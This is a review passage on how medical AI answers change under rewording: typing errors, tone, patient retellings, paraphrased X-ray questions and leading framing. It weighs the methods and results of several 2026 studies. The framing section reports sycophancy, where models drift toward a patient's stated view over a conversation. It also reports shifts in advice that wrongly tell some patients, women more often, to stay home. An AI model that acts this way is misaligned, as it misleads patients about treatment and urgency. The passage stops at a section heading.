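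One safeguard is to list the facts that must not change before rewriting a case. For each case, Xia recorded when the problem began, what brought it on, the main symptom, the associated symptoms and the important negative findings. Any rewrite that departed from this list was redone. Only the main complaint and the history of the illness were reworded, while past history and examination results stayed word for word. Checking a rewrite against such a list protects the facts on it but doesn't show what the rewriter added.

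Singh and colleagues checked the retellings for both missing facts and additions. An AI auditor confirmed that all 3,000 retellings contained every original fact. Three AI judges then looked for additions that could affect diagnosis or treatment, and found at least one in 79 to 94% of the patients' versions, depending on the judge and the voice. For the clinical versions, the judges' figures were 23%, 38% and 61%, with the highest coming from the model that had written the retellings. All three judges found more additions in the patients' versions, so those versions probably do contain more, but the actual number of additions is uncertain.

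Entailment is a stricter standard. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two texts have the same content if each entails the other. If a rewrite adds that the patient took a herbal remedy, the rewrite still entails the original, but the original does not entail the rewrite. Checking both directions therefore catches the addition.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, applied this standard to yes/no questions about chest X-rays. GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases of each question. A second model kept a paraphrase *p* of a question *q* only if

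answer to *p* on image *x* = answer to *q* on image *x*, for every possible chest X-ray *x*.

The model that judged the paraphrases rejected 93.3% of those that used negation, which can reverse a question's meaning, as when "Is there X?" becomes "Is X absent?" A third model gave the same judgement on 458 of 500 pairs.

No model can check every possible X-ray, so both models judged from the words alone and could have made the same mistake. Sadanandan and Behzadan give "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" as an example of identical meaning. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and "collapsed lung" is its everyday name. But radiologists also use "collapse" when part of a lung has lost its air because of a blocked airway. If an X-ray shows only this kind of collapse, the right answer could be "no" to the first question and "yes" to the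 second.

In back-translation, one translator puts a text into another language, a second translates it back without seeing the original, and a reviewer compares the result with the original. The reviewer will often notice a missing symptom, but tone and dialect rarely survive translation, so the method is better for checking facts than register. Xia uses the term for a simpler procedure, in which bilingual clinical staff translated the Chinese cases into English and other clinicians compared the facts. English has no equivalents for Chinese dialect words, so the English "dialect" version used colloquialisms and clipped sentences instead.

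Review by physicians can catch problems that a comparison of facts misses. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 60 published test cases as patients' messages. A physician who had not seen any model's answers scored each rewrite separately for facts, urgency and how plausible the patient's voice was. A physician who had seen the answers might have looked harder for differences between a case and its rewrite when models had disagreed on that pair.

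The physician judged that 54 rewrites were fully faithful to the facts but only 52 left the urgency unchanged, so at least two kept the facts but changed how urgent the case seemed. Of the eight rewrites the researchers replaced, four had softened signs of urgency, two had weakened the link in time between symptoms and test results, one had made a relative the narrator, and one had added "I don't have labs". A second physician might have flagged a somewhat different set.

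Reviewers can also be too lenient. Three physicians rated 300 retellings for Singh and colleagues, and in 900 ratings they never flagged a missing or altered fact. The retellings may have preserved the facts very well, or the raters may have overlooked problems, and the data can't show which. Planting a few deliberate errors would have helped test whether the raters noticed them. The realism scores give some reason to doubt the ratings, since one physician gave every retelling the top mark and the other two agreed only weakly.

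Researchers can ask doctors what they would do for the patient, rather than whether two wordings are equivalent, and see whether the wording changes their decisions. In the 2026 study by Gourabathina and colleagues, three physicians read each version of a case, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers then repeated their analysis using only cases where the majority decision had stayed the same. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove equivalence. One decision was whether the patient should come to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department. The answer is "yes" both for someone who can wait a week and for someone who should leave now, so a large change in urgency could go unnoticed.

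The human benchmark can also be unreliable. In the 2025 study, Gourabathina and colleagues used 36 medical students, whose agreement was only 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When readers disagree this much about one wording, a study needs many of them to show that a second wording changes their answers.

### Can two natural wordings ever be equivalent?

One could object that no two wordings in natural speech are perfectly equivalent. Someone who writes "retrosternal" probably has medical training, and someone who writes "phantoms" may believe in them. Every choice of words is evidence of something, so there could always be a reason to answer differently. Singh and colleagues concede that their retellings are not minimal pairs, which differ in only one feature.

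Two wordings are clinically equivalent if each clinician would treat both alike, even if the information in them isn't identical. In one pair from Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a young man with diabetes reports his blood results. The original gives the normal range for each abnormal value, and the patient's version leaves the ranges out. A clinician knows them, so the facts and the urgency are the same. Equivalence doesn't require clinicians to agree with each other about the right level of urgency, and they often don't. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician re-examine 15 contested answers, the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six.

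Testers can also put a limit on how much imperfect pairs could have affected the result. Suppose a system's answer changes on 12% of pairs, and reviewers find that 5% of the pairs differ in facts or urgency. Even if the answer changed on every one of those faulty pairs, that leaves

12% − 5% = 7%

of all pairs, in which the wordings were equivalent and the answer still changed. Run-to-run variation may account for some of these. If 13% of the pairs were faulty, as in the first set of rewrites by Fraile Navarro and colleagues (8 of 60), the faulty pairs alone could explain the whole 12%.

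Reviewing a random sample of pairs gives only an estimate of the share that are faulty. If reviewers find no faults in *n* pairs, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 5% for 60 pairs and 1% for 300. This assumes the reviewers would notice every fault.

A tester can also check whether an effect persists in the cleanest pairs. When Singh and colleagues kept only cases with an explicit age and at most one relevant addition per retelling, the loss of accuracy they had found shrank but did not disappear. When a system's answers barely change, the tester can compare the difference with an equivalence margin, as Xia did.

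Equivalent pairs alone can't show that a system responds to the details of a question, because a system that told everybody to see a doctor within a week would pass. A test therefore also needs pairs that differ in one important fact and should get different answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan kept their rejected negations as a separate set, which could serve this purpose for X-ray questions. For headaches, a tester could change only the time the pain took to peak, from "over the afternoon" to "within seconds", and check that the advice becomes more urgent.

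## Do small changes of wording alter the answer?

Small changes of wording alter some of the answers that medical AI gives. The number of altered answers depends on the model, the kind of change and how researchers count them. Most of the evidence comes from models that are small or several years old.

### Typing errors, spacing and capitals

A message with a few misspellings usually gives a clinician the same facts as a tidy one. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models treat the two alike by making nine changes to patients' messages. The set included 61 messages from invented cancer patients, each with a short medical record, and 147 posts from the Reddit forum AskDocs. Simple programs made five of the changes, such as adding typing errors to 3% of the characters. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, made the other four: it swapped the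 patient's gender, removed mentions of it, made the message sound unsure, or made it "colourful" with exclamations and words like "really".

GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med each replied to every version three times. Llama-3-8B then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test, referral or similar. The researchers also resubmitted the original messages to measure how much the advice varied from run to run. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the changes in advice on managing at home exceeded that variation. The last column covers only messages for which the researchers had a clinician's judgement.

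| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Advice changed to managing at home | Changed to managing at home, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
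| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Unsure tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The paper's best-known figure, a shift of 7 to 9%, counts advice that changed in either direction, not only towards managing at home. The shift towards managing at home averaged about 5 points, and about 4 points among patients who should have sought care. Typing errors made the advice less consistent, but their effect on its direction was too small to distinguish from chance.

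Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, because errors in one direction replaced errors in the other. But wrongly staying at home may harm a patient far more than an unnecessary visit to the doctor, which takes an afternoon.

Women fared worse than men in some respects. Under most of the changes, the models' advice on whether to see a clinician shifted more often for women, and the models more often wrongly stopped recommending a visit. When the text contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Advice on managing at home varied more for men, but women were more often wrongly told to stay at home. When the researchers removed the gender markers and had each model guess the patient's gender, they found similar gaps between the patients guessed to be women and those guessed to be men.

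Llama-3-8B did not always remove gender correctly. In the paper's example, it changed "Gender: Female" to "Gender: male" in the record of a 51-year-old woman and called her an "individual" further down. Contradictory records may therefore explain some of the effect attributed to removing gender.

In a further test, the same four models diagnosed 1,333 exam and skin cases with seven of the nine changes. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the model received the complete case and 7.6 points when it questioned a simulated patient. Gourabathina and colleagues write that conversation amplifies the problem, but the two drops are practically the same. The drops were also surprisingly similar across the changes. Putting the text in lower case reduced accuracy by 7.7 points and typing errors reduced it by 7.0, although lower case leaves every word intact. Because such different changes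 had nearly the same effect, some other difference between the original and altered runs may have contributed.

Much heavier damage to a text can have little effect on performance. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, introduced typing errors at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, replaced words with similar-sounding ones ("disease" with "decease"), or deleted up to half of the words. A GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT (an older, much smaller language model) then judged the emotion in tweets, sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and answered questions about medical notes. In 56% of the 270 combinations of task, model, score and damage, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. It fell by more than half in 15 combinations, 12 of them on the tweets.

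Deleting words did the most harm, which is unsurprising because a deleted word may be the symptom, so that result reflects missing facts rather than paraphrase. Some of the improvements are also less impressive than they look. One abstract on gallbladder cancer was labelled "digestive system disease", and a model was marked wrong for classifying it as a tumour. When the words "carcinoma" and "cancer" were damaged, the model switched to the expected label, so losing the most important information in the text improved its score.

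Joshi cites an estimate that about 14% of health queries to search engines contain a typing error. But hardly anyone mistypes at a rate of 30%, so the 3% rate in *The Medium is the Message* is closer to what a chatbot receives.

### Tone, and whether people are steadier

The colourful tone had the largest effect in the table, and it shifted the models towards less care. Words like "really" can make a symptom sound more severe, which would justify more care, so the medical facts can't explain the shift.

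A doctor may also react to a patient's tone, so a fair test of the models needs a human comparison. The MedPerturb study by Gourabathina and colleagues compares the models with the medical students described earlier. Its dataset has 800 texts made from 200 originals. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med answered the same three questions as the students, about whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, and needed tests or referrals.

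The students recommended managing at home far more often, by about 37 percentage points on average. The models almost never recommended it, and they almost always wanted a test or referral. To compare steadiness, the researchers calculated the mutual information between the answers to the original text (*a*) and to the altered text (*b*):

I = Σ P(a, b) × log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. A high value means the answer to the original predicts the answer to the altered version well. The students' values were higher for nearly all questions and changes. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that gender and style influence models more than people.

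That conclusion does not follow, because mutual information also depends on how often the answer is yes. For example, a model that says yes to managing at home in 2% of cases and never changes an answer has a mutual information of 0.14 bits. A student who says yes in 40% of cases and changes one answer in five, equally often in each direction, has 0.26 bits, nearly twice as much despite being less consistent. (These numbers are invented, but the models' actual rate of yes answers was also near zero.) The study may still be right about the models, but a direct count of changed answers would be better evidence.

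In another part of the study, the researchers did count changed answers, and the students' answers changed more than the models'. GPT-4 turned 100 cases into simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarised what the patient had said. When given the summaries instead of the original cases, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often. The models' recommendations hardly changed.

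The models' steadier answers do not show that they interpreted the cases better than the students did. A summary contains only what the simulated doctor asked about, so a student who saw less cause for concern may have been responding correctly to a missing finding. A model that recommends tests for nearly everyone will give steady answers whatever the text leaves out. Some of the variation in the students' answers is also ordinary disagreement between students, because no student read two versions of the same case.

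### Paraphrased exam questions

Changed answers are easy to count in multiple-choice questions because each answer is a single letter. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, had a model reword 200 questions in ten ways each, for instance by spelling out abbreviations, reordering sentences or replacing medical terms with everyday ones. After checks by three entailment models, two AI judges and a clinician, 1,761 rewordings remained. Sixteen open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters then answered the questions. The researchers took each model's most probable letter as its answer, without random sampling, so run-to-run variation can't explain the changed answers.

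Depending on the model and the question set, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed the answer. Between 15% and 37% of questions had at least one wording that turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. The first range is closer to the risk for any one patient, whose question is asked in only one wording.

The flips were not spread evenly. On one question set, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 7% of rewordings, and each question had about nine of them. If flips struck at random, the share of questions with at least one flip would be

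1 − 0.93⁹ = 48%.

Rewording switched 20% of answers between right and wrong. This figure leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, but there can't have been many of those, because the model got 80% of the original questions right. Most changes must therefore come from a minority of questions. These are probably the ones where the model was already almost equally confident in two options, because rewording typically moved a model's confidence by only 4 to 9 percentage points.

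Reframing the question (restructuring it without suggesting an answer) and replacing clinical terms with lay language were among the most disruptive rewordings. Abbreviations and switching from active to passive sentences were less disruptive. Extra medical training did not reliably help. The medical model Qwen3 8B Biomedical had the highest score on the original MedQA questions (72%) but also the largest share of fragile questions (37%).

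Part of the instability came from compression, which the researchers used to store the models' numbers in less memory. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B without compression, its flip rate on that question set fell from 7% to 3%, and its share of fragile questions fell from 20% to 12%. The medical model MedQwen2.5 7B improved by about as much on the same questions, and the other six models that the researchers ran again changed less. On MedQA, however, Qwen2.5 7B had a smaller share of fragile questions with compression (18%) than without it (25%). A hospital that runs a compressed copy of a model on its own computers can't assume that a test of the full version applies to its copy.

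A model can also give the same wrong answer however a question is worded. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, gave five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters 600 questions in five styles, including formal, simplified and bare. Gemma 2, the smallest model, was the most consistent and the least accurate of those trained to follow instructions. On 77 of 200 MedQA questions, it gave the same wrong answer in all five styles. Another model, Meditron-7B, gave no usable answer in 99% of its attempts on one question set. Hariprasad included such failures in the consistency score, so a model that never answers would appear almost perfectly consistent.

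Larger models seem to be less affected by changes of style. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, a study from Amazon, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the answer options from 512 MedQA cases and asked nine open models for a diagnosis. One version of each case used an informal style and another used abbreviations. DeepSeek-R1 and some other models lost little or no accuracy on either version. But the abbreviations were mostly easy, such as "pt" for patient and "bp" for blood pressure, so the result may not hold for ambiguous ones like "MS".

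Irrelevant detail did more damage. Cai and colleagues scattered ten medically meaningless sentences through each case, as if the man with chest pressure also talked about his new car. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38.9% to 29.5%, the largest loss in the study. Further tests on the same model help to explain why:

| What the researchers added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.9% |
| One irrelevant sentence | 35.4% |
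| Five irrelevant sentences | 29.2% |
| Ten, scattered through the case | 29.5% |
| Ten, in a single block | 32.9% |
| Blank space of the same length as ten sentences | 39.0% |

The blank space did no harm, so the cause was what the sentences said, not the length of the text. Five sentences did as much harm as ten. The larger models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, were affected relatively little. Adding sentences resembles what patients do, though it is not strictly paraphrase. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of medical conversations in which fewer than 20% of the words were medically significant.

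One clinician reviewed 51 cases for each of these two changes, the informal style and the irrelevant sentences, and found no faults. By the rule given earlier, up to 3/51 of the cases, or about 6%, could still be faulty. That is too few to explain a loss of 9 points, but it could explain the smaller losses.

### Paraphrased questions about X-rays

When a model also receives an image, it can give stable answers for a bad reason. PSF-Med, a set of X-ray questions by Sadanandan and Behzadan, pairs 26,850 questions with 92,856 paraphrases. Its 9,785 X-rays come from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On the American X-rays, between 3.3% and 36.8% of paraphrases changed a model's answer, depending on the model. A version of Google's MedGemma-4B that the researchers had trained further had the lowest rate, and RadFM, an older radiology model, had the highest. Without the extra training, MedGemma-4B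 changed its answer on 6.7% of paraphrases.

Synonyms such as "enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly" flipped the answer in 6% to 8% of cases, and changes of sentence structure did so in 10% to 15%. The rate rose to between 25% and 35% when the paraphrase changed how the question asked about a finding, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" Sadanandan and Behzadan treat the two questions as equivalent. A radiologist might not always agree, because a faint shadow could be a sign of a mass without being enough to confirm one, so some of these flips may be reasonable.

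Differences in formality seem to partly explain why the answer changes. Inside MedGemma-4B, the researchers found a component that was highly active for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and almost inactive for "Big heart?" Formal wording pushed the model towards "no" and casual wording towards "yes". They then took 158 cases where rewording had clearly changed the answer and cancelled the change in this component. This restored the original answer in 23 cases, so the component contributes to the problem but is far from the only cause.

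The two general-purpose models in the study, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had flip rates of 19.3% and 22.8% on American X-rays. But the researchers tested them on only the 500 hardest questions, chosen because other models had flipped on them. The rates therefore can't be compared with those of the other models, and they are weak evidence of how often these two would flip on ordinary questions. On the Spanish X-rays, GPT-5-mini got 5.6% of the answers right, far worse than random guessing would do on mostly yes-or-no questions, so the selection or the scoring probably distorted the results.

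A model can have a low flip rate without using the image. If 8 of 100 X-rays show a collapsed lung, a model that always answers "no", however the question is worded, never flips and is right 92 times, but it misses all 8 patients. To detect whether a model ignores the image, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image and, in a separate test, with another patient's X-ray.

| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with a grey image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
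|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the most stable and depended least on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan see a trade-off in which a model that uses the image more is also more sensitive to how the question directs its interpretation of the image.

A model could read every X-ray correctly and still give the same answer to the real X-ray and a grey image 85% of the time. This would happen if it said "no" to every grey image and "no" was the right answer for 85% of the real X-rays. The 85% figure therefore does not mean that the model ignored the X-ray 85% of the time. Comparing models on the same questions is more informative, and suggests that the larger MedGemma relied more on the text.

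However, the evidence for a general trade-off is thin. CheXagent was worse on both counts than MedGemma-4B, flipping more and using the image less. In the study's main results for the American X-rays, the order of the two MedGemma models is reversed, with the larger one flipping on 10.6% of paraphrases and the smaller one on 6.7%. The two analyses used different sets of questions, which may be the reason. Even so, a flip rate for an image-reading system means little unless the tester also checks that the answers depend on the image.

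### Leading questions

Yun and colleagues' study of framing used the newest large models in these experiments. The researchers took the treatment and the condition from each of 368 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of clinical trials, and put them into templates such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Other templates mentioned cost, time pressure, or the opinion of a friend, a doctor or another AI. This gave 5,888 pairs of questions in technical language, and 726 more in plain language brought the total to 6,614.

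The eight models tested included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several open models with 4 to 400 billion parameters. Each question came with summaries of the trials in that review, and the model had to answer from them. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer by whether it implied that the outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or uncertain. A pair agreed if both answers fell into the same category.

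| Questions | Agreement, same wording twice | Agreement, opposite framing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical questions | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 points |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| Conversations of four messages | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |
| Plain-language questions | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 points |

All eight models gave consistent answers less often when the framing changed than when the same question was repeated, but the effect was modest. Pairs of answers to oppositely framed questions disagreed 28.0% of the time, and 23.8% of pairs would have disagreed anyway, so framing accounts for about one in seven disagreements.

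The large baseline has several possible causes. The models ran at their default settings, so their answers could vary by chance, and a pair also counted as disagreeing if one answer was "same" and the other "uncertain". The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also made mistakes. It was right 66.7% of the time on a related, harder task, and nobody systematically checked its verdicts in this study. Random mistakes would shrink the measured difference between the two conditions, so the true effect of framing could be larger than 4 points. It could also be smaller if answers that repeated the patient's negative wording misled the judge.

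Comparing the texts hardly helps to spot contradictory answers. Answers to oppositely framed questions were almost as similar in wording as answers to the same question, and they cited nearly the same trials. A patient who reads one answer cannot tell that the opposite framing would have produced a different conclusion.

In each conversation, the simulated patient pushed consistently for or against a treatment. In the favorable version, the patient asked how effective the treatment was, mentioned a friend's success and positive testimonials, asked for confirmation that it was safe, and finally thanked the model for recommending it. The unfavorable version followed the same steps against the treatment. For most models, the gap between the answers to the two versions widened as the conversation went on, though GPT-5.1 was one of two exceptions. Yun and colleagues relate the widening to sycophancy,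 the tendency of language models to agree with the user. The model's own earlier answers may add to it, since a small tilt in the first reply becomes part of the input for the next.

In the framing study, the models gave consistent answers about as often in plain as in technical wording, and framing had a similar effect in both. This seems to conflict with Alkaeed and colleagues, who found lay language to be one of the most disruptive changes. The results probably differ because the models in the framing study were given the trial summaries, in technical language, whichever way the patient asked. In a product that searches for its own evidence, a plain question may find different documents, and the answer would then be more likely to change. The plain-language part of the study also used only two of the simplest question types.

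### From the models in the experiments to current ones

The studies differ widely in how close their models are to the best ones available at the end of 2026.

| Study | Strongest models tested |
|---|---|
| Gourabathina and colleagues, *The Medium is the Message* | GPT-4 |
| Gourabathina and colleagues, MedPerturb | GPT-4 |
| Joshi | A GPT model of unstated version |
| Alkaeed and colleagues | Open models of 8 billion parameters |
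| Hariprasad | Open models of 7 billion parameters |
| Cai and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the hardest questions only |
| Yun and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

None of these studies reports results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so any statement about those models is an extrapolation, which is more plausible for some effects than for others.

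Neutral paraphrasing probably changes answers less often as models improve. The changes seem to concentrate on questions where a model rates two answers almost equally, and a model with more medical knowledge has fewer of these near-ties. The larger models' performance also dropped less in the Amazon study. The percentages for typing errors, capitals and lay terms in GPT-4 and small open models are therefore unreliable as estimates for a current leading system, but they remain relevant to small models that a clinic might run on its own computers.

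Better medical knowledge does not remove the effect of framing. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were given the relevant trials, but their answers still matched less often when the question was reworded to lean the other way. The effect depends on how readily a model goes along with the user, which in turn depends on how its developer trained it. Newer models may well be less affected, but one can't infer that from their exam scores.

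A 4-point effect would also matter more in a model whose answers vary less between runs. In the framing study, repeating the same question produced a different conclusion almost a quarter of the time. In Xia's test on hospital cases, which was a different task, the strongest current models gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in about 95% of cases. In a model that consistent, a 4-point framing effect would change nearly as many answers as run-to-run variation does.

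## Does a patient's voice lower accuracy when the facts are all there?

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether a patient's way of telling the story makes a model less accurate when the text already contains all the facts. Singh and colleagues reported in July that accuracy fell by nearly ten percentage points, while Xia reported almost no loss in November. Both studies used single submissions, but their models, cases and rewriting differed, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

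### A ten-point loss in small models

Singh and colleagues gave 12 open models 1,000 MedQA questions in the three voices described earlier. On average, the models answered 63.5% correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the voice of a patient under financial strain, and 53.1% in the voice of a patient who speaks in terms of family and tradition. They gave about 26% more wrong answers in the patients' voices, with an average error rate of 46.2% compared with 36.5% in the clinical voice.

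Every model was less accurate with both patients' voices. The average drop ranged from 6.4 points for Mistral 7B to 14.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain the drop.

The patients' versions also differed from the clinical ones in length, in added details and in how they gave the patient's age. To see whether these differences mattered, the researchers measured the loss again in subsets of the questions:

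| Questions compared | Number | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9.6 |
| Shorter half of the retellings | about half | 9.4 |
| Longer half of the retellings | about half | 9.8 |
| At most one relevant addition in each patient's version | 344 | 9.4 |
| Age given as a number in both patients' versions | 299 | 8.5 |
| Age given as a number and at most one relevant addition | 106 | 6.5 |
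| Original question attached to the financial-strain version | 84 | 6.8 |

Length and the number of relevant additions made almost no difference. A missing age explains a small part of the loss. The 6.5-point loss in the strictest subset is based on only 106 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 10.5, so the true loss there could be small or as large as in the full set.

The last row covers the 84 financial-strain versions that, like the shopkeeper's, accidentally end with the complete original question, so missing facts can't explain a drop in accuracy on them. The answering models' accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical version, compared with 8.9 points lower for the financial-strain voice overall.

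The clinical and patients' versions still differ in other ways. The writing model produced the clinical versions at a temperature of 0.25 and the patients' versions at 0.90, which makes word choice more varied. The clinical versions are in the third person and the patients' versions are in the first. The exam's closing question, such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?", appears word for word in only 30% of the financial-strain versions and 58% of the family-and-tradition versions. When a patient ends with "What's going on with me?" instead, the model being tested has to infer from the answer options what the examiner is asking.

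The clinical version may also have been easier than the original question, as the dementia case suggested. If so, part of the ten-point difference could come from the clinical wording raising accuracy rather than the patient's wording lowering it. Singh and colleagues claim only that the models are sensitive to these particular retellings, not that register alone is the cause, which seems the right reading of their data.

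### Almost no loss in leading models

Xia started from 400 outpatient and emergency records at a Shanghai hospital, covering 35 common conditions in seven specialties. Each case was worded in six registers: neutral, very polite, poorly educated, anxious, dialectal, and well informed about health. The model received the patient's sex, age band, hospital department, type of visit, main complaint and history of the illness, and had to name the most likely diagnosis. It did not receive past history or examination findings, so the rewording affected all of the clinical narrative it saw.

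Eight models answered each version three times in Chinese and three times in English, which makes 400 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 8 = 115,200 calls. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the six registers for the five models in the main analysis.

| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9–99.1% | 98.0–98.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5–98.2% | 98.4–99.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7–97.8% | 97.2–97.7% |
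| Qwen4-Max | 93.0–95.8% | 93.9–95.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3–94.0% | 92.2–94.3% |

Each model's accuracy varied by less than 3 points within a language, and it did not fall steadily as the wording moved away from the standard style. The text of Gemini 4 Carbon's leading diagnosis differed between the neutral and poorly educated versions in 22 of the 400 cases (5.5%), but only in details such as whether coronary disease affected a single vessel. In 8% of cases, the model did not give the same diagnosis in all three runs, so 22 cases is no more than one would expect without any rewording.

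Xia had set an equivalence margin of 3 points for accuracy. The largest measured difference from the neutral register was 2.67 points, but for five combinations of model and register, all involving Qwen4-Max or GPT-6.2 Sol, the 95% confidence interval extended past the margin by up to 1.83 points, so a difference of nearly 5 points remains possible in at least one of them. The study therefore did not show equivalent accuracy for those five combinations. Xia argues that they should be judged by the size of the measured difference, but an equivalence test is passed only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The study's other main measure, the similarity of the answers, stayed within its own margin throughout.

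### Why the results differ

Xia's main models are far stronger, which may explain the difference, but the July study gives little direct support for this because its larger models did not lose less than its smaller ones. If anything, the more accurate models lost more. Mistral 7B got 53.0% right in the clinical voice and lost 6.4 points, while Llama 3.1 8B got 72.9% right and lost 13.1. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model closer to guessing has less accuracy to lose. The study also compared only models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, so it can't show what happens in much larger ones.

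Tests in other languages suggest that stronger models lose less accuracy when the wording changes. *HealMed* (2026) compared 14 models on expert-checked medical questions in nine languages. In the three languages with the least digital text, the five proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, lost between 1.9 and 5.5 points. The open models Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B lost 9.7 and 26.8 points. The proprietary models still got 79% to 84% of questions right in those three languages, so their scores could have fallen much further. This evidence is indirect, because switching from English to Zulu is a much bigger change than switching from a doctor's wording to a patient's.

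However, Xia also tested two weak models, and patients' registers hardly affected them either. Across registers, MedGemma 1.5 4B got between 54.1% and 57.5% right, and Gemma 3 4B between 63.2% and 65.6%. In the July study, an earlier MedGemma model of the same size lost 13.3 points. Xia set the two weak models aside because their results varied from run to run, but that variation largely averages out over 400 cases with three runs each, so a 13-point loss would almost certainly have been visible.

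The two studies tested similar small models, which had similar accuracy on the standard wording. With the patients' texts, accuracy was much lower in one study and about the same in the other. The strength of the models can't be the whole explanation, so something about the cases or the rewriting must matter too.

#### Easy cases and the accuracy ceiling

The 35 conditions were common, the presentations typical and the records complete, and Xia limits the conclusion to cases like these. The model's input also included the hospital department. Chest pressure is easier to diagnose in a patient at a cardiology clinic than in one who writes to a chatbot.

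When a model gets 98% of the cases right, even a large proportional increase in its errors barely lowers its accuracy. If patients' voices increased its errors by 26%, as they did for the small models in July, its error rate would rise from 2% to about 2.5%, and its accuracy would fall by about half a point. Even if its errors doubled to 4%, the 2-point drop would be within the 3-point margin. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate in Chinese ranged from 0.9% to 2.1% across registers, which is roughly 4 patients out of 400 in one register and 8 in another. That difference could easily be chance.

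The result for the top three models therefore shows that register lowers accuracy very little on easy cases. It can't show whether register makes errors proportionally more likely, which we would need to know to predict the loss of accuracy on hard cases. But the ceiling does not explain why the two 4B models' accuracy was steady, since they got more than a third of the cases wrong.

#### Records in a different style, or patients' stories

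The texts were very different. Xia's cases came from notes in which a clinician had already chosen and ordered the relevant facts. The median history of the illness was only 106 Chinese characters long. The version for a poorly educated patient replaced medical terms with everyday ones and broke up the sentences, but it was hardly longer than the neutral version and reads like a short record.

The patients in the July study talk about their lives as well as their symptoms. The shopkeeper with dementia worries about losing his shop and explains that a visit to the doctor costs him a week's profit. On average, the patients' versions are more than twice as long as the clinical ones. A model has to find the symptoms among the extra details, and those details may point towards a wrong option. Exam writers make the wrong options plausible, so even a slight hint could lead the model to choose one.

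The Amazon study described earlier supports this. Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy more than an informal style did, and five of them lowered it as much as ten. If the effect of distraction levels off that quickly, Singh and colleagues would find the same loss in their shorter and longer retellings, because even the shorter ones contain plenty of distraction. Their check on additions covered clinically relevant details, so it doesn't rule out distraction either.

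The two studies therefore probably measured different things. Xia mostly tested vocabulary, tone and sentence structure, while the July study also added a life story. Neither used patients' own words. A system that copes with changes in wording may still fail when a life story is added, and real messages can contain both.

#### Diagnosis without urgency

Xia's prompt asked for warning signs and next steps as well as a diagnosis, but the accuracy score covered only the leading diagnosis. A model could correctly name angina whatever the patient's tone and still tell an anxious patient to go to hospital today and a polite one to book an appointment. Advice on whether to stay at home did change in the tests of typing errors and tone described earlier.

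This limits what the study shows about safety, but it doesn't explain the conflict. In the July study, voice lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 points on questions that asked for a diagnosis, which is the outcome Xia measured. The average loss on all questions was about the same.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

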